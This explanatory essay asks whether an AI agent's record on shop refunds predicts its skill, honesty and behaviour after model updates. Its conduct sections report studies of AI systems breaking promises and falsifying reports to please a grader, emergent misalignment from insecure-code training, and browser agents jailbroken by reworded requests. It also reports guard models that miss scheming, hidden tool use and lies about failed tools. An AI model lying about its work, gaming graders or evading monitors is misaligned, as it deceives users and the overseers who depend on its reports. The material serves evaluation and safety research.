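A change in the mix of refunds could reverse the ranking of two agents. A rival to the shop's agent that made no errors on routine refunds but got 6% of disputed ones wrong would have an overall error rate of 0.30% on the present mix, lower than the agent's 0.35%. On an even mix of routine and disputed refunds, the rival's rate would rise to 3%, higher than the agent's expected 2.55%.

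### A general factor in language models

Large language models are trained on such varied text that it is hard to say what is unfamiliar to them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for models that interpret both pictures and text. It contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that look unusual or have little to do with the main subject of the picture. Ten leading models did notably worse on these than on ordinary examples. Part of the drop is due to selection, because the researchers used other picture-and-text models to find objects that were hard to match with their names. Still, a model can do well on ordinary examples of a category and fail on unusual ones.

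Researchers can give many models many different tests and see whether the same models do well on all of them. Psychologists have long done this with people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. Statisticians look for such a general factor by giving each person one number, chosen to account for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. In humans, this number typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

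The share is higher for language models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It attributes this high share partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

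Even if general ability explains 75% of the variance in a score, the standard deviation of what remains is half the original, since √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Someone who knew a model's general ability exactly could therefore predict its next score only about twice as precisely as someone who knew nothing about it.

An AI system's record on one task only partly predicts its performance on another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. With a correlation of r, knowing one score reduces the standard deviation of the other to √(1 − r²) of its original size, which is 83% for the lower correlation and 68% for the higher one. One test result therefore removes between about a sixth and a third of the uncertainty about another.

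Progress over time inflates these correlations. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, so any two benchmarks will rise together over the years even if they are otherwise barely related. A correlation produced this way doesn't help an owner choose among models on sale today. Krakauer also analysed separate periods, using four benchmarks. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. By then developers had begun to offer models that reason at length before answering, and a second factor appeared to separate skill at long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall. But the later group has only four models, and Krakauer says he can't confirm the change statistically. Models released around the same time may also differ less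 in general ability, which would lower the factor's share even if they were no more specialised than before.

The variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain seems to depend on the content of the tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds that scores on a general-knowledge test and a school mathematics test are more closely related than general ability would predict, probably because the knowledge test includes science and mathematics questions. Scores on a common-sense test and a test of resisting popular falsehoods are less closely related than general ability would predict. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between a coding test and a hard knowledge test was only 0.04, though he required only five models to calculate a correlation.

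### Strong at one task and weak at the next

A general factor ranks models against one another but does not measure how well any of them does a particular job. Even the best agent available may be good at one task and poor at another that looks similar.

An AI system can be much better at one kind of work than another, even within the same company and field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the performance of agents doing the company's own research uneven, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the figures. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for users. A manager who had seen the agents only on training runs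 would have expected about three times the success they had with inference code.

Results from different fields can be further apart. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. In results Anthropic published that November, the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects. The percentages measure different things, since a mathematics answer only has to be correct, while a freelance project has to be at least as good as a human professional's. Still, a buyer who needs ordinary office projects done would learn little from the mathematics score.

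METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has tried to measure skill in different fields on a common scale, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine existing benchmarks. The best models at the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and mathematics contests, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen.

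The formula behind these estimates shows what such a gap means for a user:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

where h is the model's time horizon, t is the time a person would need for the task, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses a β of about 0.6 where it has only overall scores. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then complete a ten-minute task 88% of the time. If its horizon in another field were 50 times shorter, it would complete a ten-minute task there only 20% of the time.

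These horizons are now out of date, and the estimates were rough to begin with. By January 2026, METR (2026) put the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, with a margin of error from under two hours to over twenty. METR also repeats that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. In the 2025 comparison, computer use was roughly two years behind software but improving about as fast, so a weak field may reach the present level of a strong one fairly soon. But Tesla's driver-assistance software was improving much more slowly.

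Part of the gap in computer use may have had little to do with reasoning. METR cites one screen-based benchmark's developers, who observed that 75% of the failures they examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Similarly, the shop's agent could understand an insurance claim perfectly well but mishandle the insurer's software. People couldn't foresee this from its refund record, because the agent has only ever used the shop's tools.

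Price and length can also be poor guides to difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1 model. On several video tests, video length hardly mattered. So an owner can't assume that small insurance claims are easy. Starting with them limits the cost of each mistake but may not reduce the number of mistakes.

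### Predicting which cases will go wrong

An agent with mediocre average performance can still be useful if people can predict which cases it will get wrong and send those to a person. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving system that detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night. This system may be safer than one that fails less often but unpredictably, because the driver knows when to take over.

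*PredictaBoard* tests how well small programs called assessors can estimate the chance that a given language model will answer a question correctly, before the model has seen the question. The researchers combined 41 language models with twelve kinds of assessor. They trained the assessors on results from MMLU-Pro, a large test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and then tested their forecasts on other MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of different reasoning tasks.

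The forecasts were weak even on the familiar test. One measure of an assessor is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Most assessors scored close to 0.5, and the best scored near 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured what share of questions a user could accept while keeping errors below a set limit. For the best pairs, this share was reasonable with a limit of 20% but dropped sharply with a limit of 10%. The share was lower still on the unfamiliar test, where different pairs did best.

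Those assessors were simple and used only the text of the question, so more advanced methods may do better. But the result matters for any shop that relies on a filter to pass hard cases to a clerk, because the filter's track record may transfer no better than the agent's.

Looking inside a model can help predict whether it will answer new questions correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, study tasks where researchers already know something about how a model reaches its answer. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts, and particular internal signals carry the result of the comparison. To check a new question, the researchers copy those signals from the new question into the model while it works on old questions that it is known to answer correctly.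 If its answers change as the copied signals should make them, the model is probably still using its usual method, and its answer to the new question is more likely to be right.

In the price task, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The model's confidence also became much worse at predicting which answers were right, with its score falling from 0.79 to 0.63 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The score for the researchers' method fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Across ten such changes, their method predicted best in eight and beat earlier methods by 13.84% on average.

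Most of this work used a single small model, Llama-3-8B, and the method requires access to the model's internals and some knowledge of how it does the task. A company that rents a model over the internet has neither. Still, the result suggests why two systems with equal records in one setting can perform so differently in another. A correct answer in the old setting can come from a method that will still work in the new one or from a shortcut that won't.

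### The same problem in other words

A new setting may describe the same decision differently. A shop's form might describe a broken vase in terms of an unhappy customer, while an insurer's form might describe it as a "loss event", even though the facts and the money involved are the same. An agent that responds only to what matters should make the same decision in both cases.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested this with seven standard games from experimental economics. They wrote 40 versions of each game, changing the story but not the choices or payoffs. For each model, they used some versions to fit a simple formula that predicted its choices from the payoffs, then applied the formula to a version they had held back. They compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted directly to the held-back version. They measured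 the gap on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest change that replacing one formula with the other could make to the average of any score between 0 and 1.

The average gap for the four main models was 0.349. It was 0.052 in a choice between lotteries, but 0.525 in both the trust game, where one player decides how much money to entrust to another, and the dictator game, where a player decides how much to give away. The gap was largest in games that raise questions of fairness and smallest where the problem was mostly arithmetic. The 0.349 figure is a worst case and doesn't mean that 35% of the choices changed. The dictator game also has no correct amount to give away, so the experiment measures consistency more than skill.

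Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average gap from 0.373 to 0.326, but widened the gap in the ultimatum game, where a second player can reject an unfair offer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, had gaps of 0.049, 0.129 and 0.049 in the three games it played, close to the best results from the other models. The main models were mostly small or old, and stronger ones may well be more consistent. Even so, disputed refunds resemble the trust game more than the lottery, because they depend on whom to believe and what is fair.

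### Which transfers of skill the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using an agent's record to rank it against other candidates for closely related work. If three agents have handled refunds at similar shops, the best of them is a sensible first choice for a fourth shop, provided that the cases are broadly similar and nobody is selecting them to exploit a weakness. If the mix of cases is about to change, the owner should rank the agents on the type that will become more common. For example, if the owner expects more disputes, they should compare the agents' results on disputed refunds and largely ignore their overall results.

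The refund record and general test scores are good enough for drawing up a shortlist of agents for insurance work, but not for estimating an error rate. The correlations above describe differences between models, while the owner needs to know how often one agent will be wrong, so none of them can be converted into an effective sample size for insurance claims. Large gaps between tasks in the same field are also common enough that she should not assume a strong refund agent will be even adequate at insurance.

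The gaps that matter most for everyday work are large enough to show up in a small trial. Suppose the owner hopes for an error rate of 5% on insurance claims and the true rate is 16%, as in the example of the remade pictures. If a clerk checks 100 of the agent's decisions, chosen at random, the chance of finding five errors or fewer is less than one in a thousand.

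## Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

A clerk who checks 100 of an AI agent's decisions on insurance claims will learn how often the agent gets them right. She will learn less about its conduct, meaning whether it is honest, stays within its permissions and reports its failures. Conduct is separate from competence, the ability to do the work. If an agent is refunding a shop's customer and the payment system times out, a competent agent tries again. If the second attempt also fails, an agent with good conduct reports the failure instead of closing the request and assuring the customer that the money is on its way.

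As far as anybody knows, the seven errors in the refund record are errors of competence. The agent's conduct looks perfect, but most refunds gave it nothing to gain by misbehaving. Training can give an agent something to gain. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If finishing tasks scored well, the model may tend to finish them by any available means, or to make them look finished. It then has something to gain from misconduct whenever honest work would leave a task visibly undone.

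Suppose a payment failed or a document was missing in only 30 of the 2,000 refunds. An honest agent and an opportunistic one would have acted differently only in those 30. Even if the agent behaved well every time, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of misconduct in such cases at 10%, not the 0.15% calculated from all 2,000 refunds. If there were no such cases, the two agents' records would be identical, however long they were. Swindlers exploit this weakness when they build a good reputation on small deals before a large fraud.

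### Conduct that spreads from one subject to another

A clean record on easy cases would still be some evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if its conduct in different situations had common causes. Striking evidence for common causes comes from teaching a model to misbehave in one narrow way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to harmless questions that had nothing to do with code, such as praising Nazi ideology and asserting that AIs should enslave humans.

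Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and had another model judge the answers. The judge rated 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When they used the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

Their control experiments help explain the effect. It did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Only the request differed in the second case, so the model seems to have picked up something about the intent behind the answers. Other researchers have since found internal features, including one they call a "toxic persona", that become stronger when training produces the effect and then become active on unrelated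 questions.

Even this spread depended on the situation. The retrained models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked for replies formatted as computer code, which resembled the training examples. Some models that had seemed fine on the ordinary questions misbehaved when they had to answer in a Python template. Betley and colleagues could also produce a model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, so a buyer who never used the trigger would see no misbehavior.

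Good conduct can also carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. These conversations made up only 5% of the training, and a comparison model received ordinary training instead. The specially trained model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When all of the special conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

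Outside researchers have had mixed success repeating this. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data weren't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

All these experiments study what training does to a model rather than what an owner can infer from its record, but they do give her a reason to treat a lie in one task as evidence that the model may lie in others. If the refund agent invented a payment confirmation, she should also worry about its reports on insurance claims, because whatever caused the lie may affect those too. A clean record is much weaker evidence that the agent will be honest elsewhere, since it may only mean that nothing prompted the agent to lie.

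### Why varied training favours general habits

Researchers have begun to work out which traits spread during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In simplified form, it is

change in average trait = covariance of trait with relative reward + change in transmission

The first term covers selection, in which training makes high-scoring outputs more common, along with whatever traits they happen to have. The second covers changes in the trait itself as the model learns. To test the selection term, the researchers held the second term at zero and trained a model on school mathematics problems while tracking three of its internal features. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers was associated with the direction in which training changed it, but not with the size of the change.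 A trait can therefore become more common because it accompanies success, whether or not it helps produce that success.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a related framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, for example, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in a hundredth of the training, while a strategy that works on all of them is reinforced throughout. *Physics of RL* had earlier proposed the same hypothesis, based on a mathematical toy model in which a strategy that is very rare at the start can still win if the training is diverse enough.

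A model can succeed in almost every setting either by doing honest work or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The second strategy is less reassuring, because a model that had learned it would follow the same rule in every setting, but its behaviour would still change whenever the rewarded behaviour changed.

### The same model in a different situation

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's o3 for this strategy. A model that does what its developer wants behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developer and grader agree. To make them disagree, the researchers trained two copies of o3 on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership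 wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
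| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved much worse than the other when it expected honesty to score badly. Someone who saw only how it behaved when it expected honesty to score well would think it was the more trustworthy of the two. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

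Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment on trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the late version favoured the grader's supposed preference more than the early version did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, the two versions differed little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general. The shift towards graders was small or uncertain on two of the four main tests.

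These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so 87% is not an estimate for any product on sale. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Still, the o3 result shows how a spotless record can come from a disposition the owner would not want. If the shop audits its refunds and the insurer mainly counts closed claims, an agent like the late version could behave well at the shop and badly at the insurer.

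A model's conduct can also change when it moves from chatting to using tools. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, gave models 100 harmful tasks that involved a web browser. Models that refused such requests in a chat often complied when they were operating the browser. After people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent using GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one using OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63. Those models and figures are long out of date, but the comparison kept the model the same, so a record of refusals in chat isn't enough evidence to trust a model as an agent with tools.

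An operator can also change an agent's conduct by rewriting its instructions. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that an agent's past performance often fails to predict what it will do because its persona is so easy to switch.

An average rate of misconduct hides how much an agent's conduct varies between scenarios. Suppose a tester runs an agent through 25 scenarios equally often, and it cheats in 4% of runs. It might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or always in one and never in the other 24. An owner whose work resembled that one scenario would need to know which of these patterns produced the average.

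### Misconduct that nobody notices

A record of good conduct also depends on whether misconduct is detected. Companies increasingly rely on guard models for this, which are classifiers that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guard models catch kinds of misconduct that are missing from their training. The training data of commercial guard models already covers most known kinds, so the researchers trained their own models on a restricted set of examples and tested them on seven kinds they had held back. The benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

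They also added novelty detectors, which check whether a conversation resembles the training data instead of whether it looks safe. One uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is, and the other measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from its usual range. The table gives the share of bad conversations caught when the threshold flags 1% of familiar, safe ones.

| Kind of misconduct | Guard model alone | With both novelty detectors |
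|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Giving in to requests designed to defeat safeguards | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

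Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raised the average from 39% to 45%. That average covers eight kinds, including the familiar one. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the averages work out to about 31% and 39%.

Detection rates are lowest for misconduct specific to agents, and the shop's agent could commit two kinds of it every day. Suppose the owner's monitor caught only 0.6% of false claims that a payment had gone through. It could miss every such claim in her 2,000 refunds, even if a quarter of them contained one. She would do better to compare the agent's messages with the payment system's log, because that doesn't require a classifier to detect a lie.

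Novelty detectors also react to harmless novelty. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with both detectors it flagged 97.8%. With the activity detector alone the rate was 98.4%, and adding 20 Swahili examples to that detector's training data cut it to 7.6%. A team that can review a burst of false alarms after each change can tolerate this. But the owner most needs the alarms when the system starts a new job, and they will be least informative then because almost everything is unfamiliar.

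Training the guard model on more kinds of misconduct helped it detect some unseen kinds, such as scheming and hidden tool use, but for most unseen kinds it helped little unless the training had included something similar. The models in these tests were fairly small, and larger ones did better. Commercial monitors are also trained on far more kinds of misconduct, though they may still do badly on a kind that nobody has thought of.

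### Honesty in children

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether good conduct carries over in people. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children could, for example, change answers while marking their own tests, exaggerate their scores in an athletic contest, or keep some coins from a puzzle box. Those who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with an average correlation of about 0.23 between two tests in different settings. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is largely a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

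Walter Mischel extended the criticism to personality traits in general. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he argued that correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed about 0.30, so a trait such as "honest" is a poor guide to what somebody will do next.

In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor measure of anything, much as a single question is a poor examination. He found that averages over many occasions were far more stable. A standard formula from mental testing shows why. If any two tests have a correlation of r, the average of k tests and the average of another k tests have a correlation of

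kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If single tests correlate with each other at 0.23 on average, as in Hartshorne and May's data, the averages of two sets of nine tests would correlate at 0.73. On this view, children do differ in general honesty, but it takes many tests to see the difference.

Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that Epstein had mostly averaged over repetitions of similar situations. In their own study of students' conscientiousness, averaging over repeated occasions made behaviour within each situation look much more stable, but correlations between different situations stayed close to 0.1. A student who always handed in essays on time might keep an untidy room all year. Observing someone repeatedly in one situation establishes how they behave there, but finding out whether the behaviour is general requires observing them in different situations.

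Epstein's averages also answer an easier question than the shop owner's. She doesn't want to predict an agent's average conduct over nine new jobs. She wants to predict it in one. The correlation between the average of k tests and a single new test is

r × √(k / [1 + (k − 1)r])

With r at 0.23 and nine tests, this is 0.41. It can never exceed √r, which is 0.48, however many tests she adds.

### How many situations a record needs

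The conduct of models looks even less uniform when measured in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of conduct and related qualities, such as cheating, scheming, flattery and factual accuracy. The average correlation between tests was 0.107. That is higher than expected by chance, but far below the averages of 0.56 and 0.73 that earlier studies found between pairs of benchmarks, most of which measure skill. A single factor explained 28% of the variation in the conduct tests, compared with 75% to 90% in the benchmark studies.

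The comparison is rough because the models all came from one company and may have differed little on some tests, which lowers correlations. It therefore doesn't show that models are less consistent than children. But if the correlation between two single tests is about 0.107, each average would have to cover 23 tests, instead of nine, for two averages to correlate at 0.73. Even the average of an unlimited number of tests would correlate at only 0.33 with a single new test.

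Longer tests would add little, because each already averages over many questions. The same is true of the shop's record. Another 2,000 ordinary refunds would mostly repeat a situation the owner already understands, just as more tasks in one scaffold taught Hardy and colleagues little about the underlying model. To learn about conduct, she needs cases that differ in what the agent could gain by misbehaving. For example:

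- A payment fails twice, and only a false message would close the request.
- A refund is slightly over the limit, but the agent could split it in two.
- A required document is missing, and the agent could easily make up its contents.
- The customer threatens a bad review if the agent tells the truth.
- The instructions mention that nobody will check today's decisions.

The rule of three applies to kinds of situation as well as to individual cases. Suppose the owner picks 30 kinds of tempting situation at random from those that arise in insurance work, and the agent behaves well in all of them. She can then be 95% confident that it would misbehave in no more than about 10% of the other kinds. She also needs to test each kind repeatedly, since an agent that lies one time in ten would probably pass a single trial. Thirty trials of each kind would catch such an agent 96% of the time. That makes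 900 trials, fewer than half the number of refunds she already has. Most would have to be staged, because tempting cases are rare in ordinary work, and they should look as much like ordinary work as possible. They should also be based on insurance work, since temptations taken from refunds would leave out any that arise only with larger sums or a different grader.

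## What an update does to the record

Suppose the owner runs those 900 trials and her agent passes. A month later, the supplier of the agent's language model releases a new version. If she installs it, the agent will keep its name, its refund policy and its place in the shop's software. But the trials and the 2,000 refunds will be evidence about a configuration the shop no longer uses.

### What can change under the same name

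An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools, memory or scaffold and keep the same name. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, describe software that makes this easy. In one case, they moved an agent to a different computer and chat service and switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. The agent kept its identity, memory, code and list of past tasks, so they count it as the same agent. That makes sense for someone who wants a long-running assistant to finish what it started, but they say their results do not establish that the agent behaves as it did before.

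Sometimes the owner doesn't know that anything has changed. Many companies rent a model over the internet, and the provider can alter it without notice. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, as Cacioli notes in *Beyond the Mean* (2026). In a small trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider changed the model without announcing it. However, a model can also write different code each time by chance, and a single failure isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

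An agent can change even without an update, because its memory grows. After a few months, the shop's agent might have a note that a certain courier often damages parcels, and it would then believe damage claims it would once have doubted. It made the early refunds in its record with an almost empty memory.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured the effect of such text. They gave three models workplace decisions in which following a rule was inconvenient and somebody usually pressed the model to break it. Google's Gemma 4 made a compliant choice 91.2% of the time, which rose to 97.1% when the researchers added a short persona and three invented memories of resisting pressure. The same text made no clear difference to the other two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The persona also described rules as non-negotiable,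 so the memories may explain only part of Gemma's improvement.

Memory causes a further problem when the model changes, because the new model has to work from the old one's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, using two small models and 48 invented histories. When each model read the other's notes instead of its own, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3. Most of the notes' shortfall came from facts that the writer had left out. Facts stored in a fixed format survived the change almost perfectly. In a real shop, nothing would signal the loss, since the agent would still start and find notes to read.

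### Why an average hides new failures

Developers usually describe an update by its average score. Suppose the old version of an agent is right in 90 of 100 cases and the new version is right in 93, yet four cases that used to work now fail. The full results are then:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
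| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. There are four here, along with seven positive flips, where the new version corrects an old mistake. From the two averages alone, a reader could work out only that there were between zero and seven negative flips.

Researchers calculate the rate in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the negative flips by all cases, which gives 4% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. The less often the old version was right, the further apart the two rates are. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also calculates what share of the new version's errors are negative flips.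 Here that is four out of seven, or 57%, so more than half of the new version's errors would be in cases that the shop's staff had learned not to worry about.

### How often updates break what used to work

Negative flips were common in older language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% for some updates and tasks, and more flips when the overall improvement was small. Sheng and Lu tested five later updates, each between two versions from the same family. In the table, the first figure is the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the second is the share of formerly right answers that became wrong.

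| Update | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +3.1; 2.6% | +7.5; 5.2% | +2.1; 29.3% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +4.8; 8.1% | +23.6; 20.0% | −0.6; 29.1% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +12.7; 23.6% | +1.8; 55.2% | +1.8; 28.3% | +9.4; 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +9.2; 4.2% | +19.6; 6.1% | +8.2; 27.4% | +8.5; 11.7% |
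| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +35.6; 4.9% | +32.0; 17.7% | +14.2; 24.7% | +15.0; 12.9% |

An update's accuracy gain is a poor guide to how many correct answers it loses. Qwen 3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen 2.5 on the knowledge test, but it got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly. The lowest flip rate in the table also came with a small gain, 3.1 points. The kind of task seems to matter more. On the knowledge test, all five updates lost between a quarter and a third of the earlier model's correct answers.

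Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the knowledge test is multiple choice and the flips were concentrated among questions where the old model had been unsure. The models were also small, came out between December 2023 and April 2025, and answered without extended reasoning, so today's leading models may well do better. But even the lowest rate in the table would turn about 52 of the shop's 1,993 correct refunds into errors, compared with only seven errors at present.

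Cacioli asked each model the same 2,000 questions ten times, because a single run of each version can't show whether a change is real or random. He counted a question as changed if its score moved by more than the measured noise. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points better than Llama 3 overall, with 11.0% of questions improving and 10.3% getting worse. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, with 15.3% improving and 12.7% getting worse. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 did worse only in law.

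Cacioli's threshold for a change is low. For Llama, a shift of two answers in ten was enough, and chance alone would produce a shift that large about half the time on a question that both versions get right 50% of the time. Most of the changes were much bigger, though. With a threshold of four in ten, about 15% of all questions still changed for Llama and 24% for Qwen.

Updates meant only to make a model cheaper to run can also cause failures. *Alteron* (2026) compared successive versions of a text classifier by rewording inputs in ways that should not affect the answer. The updates were retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to copy a larger one) and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely). The paper flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, only one of them from quantization.

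A lost behaviour may also return. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave Anthropic's Haiku models Python code with small tests written into its documentation. Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A company that moved straight from Haiku 3 to Haiku 4.5 would not have seen the problem.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

The best way to find negative flips is a paired comparison, which means running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results case by case. Only the flips are evidence of which version is better, because on every other case both versions are right or both are wrong. If the update made no difference overall, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, is based on this idea.

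In the example with 100 cases, seven flips went one way and four went the other. Eleven coin tosses split at least that unevenly 55% of the time, so the test provides almost no evidence that the new version is better. If cases flipped at the same rate, the owner would need about 960 of them to have an 80% chance of confirming a real three-point improvement. If she tested each version on a separate set of cases, she would need about 1,350 cases per version.

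The rarer a regression is, the more cases the owner needs to find it. If a fraction q of cases are negative flips, the owner needs about 3/q cases for a 95% chance of including at least one, by the rule of three. A regression that affects 4% of cases should show up within about 74 cases, while one that affects one case in a thousand takes about 3,000. The shop's 2,000 old refunds would have an 86% chance of including at least one example of the rarer kind. But if a regression affects only disputed refunds and spoils 1% of them, the 100 disputes on record have only a 63% chance of including an example.

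The owner doesn't need a clerk to re-mark all 2,000 cases. *RADE* (2026) recommends first measuring how often the two versions choose different outcomes:

D = probability that the old outcome ≠ the new outcome

For the shop, the outcomes would be paying, refusing and passing the case to a clerk. If each case has one correct outcome, every negative flip must be among the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 40 refunds, a clerk only has to read those 40 to find the negative flips. The measure misses any change that leaves the outcome the same, such as a justified refusal that now comes with a false explanation.

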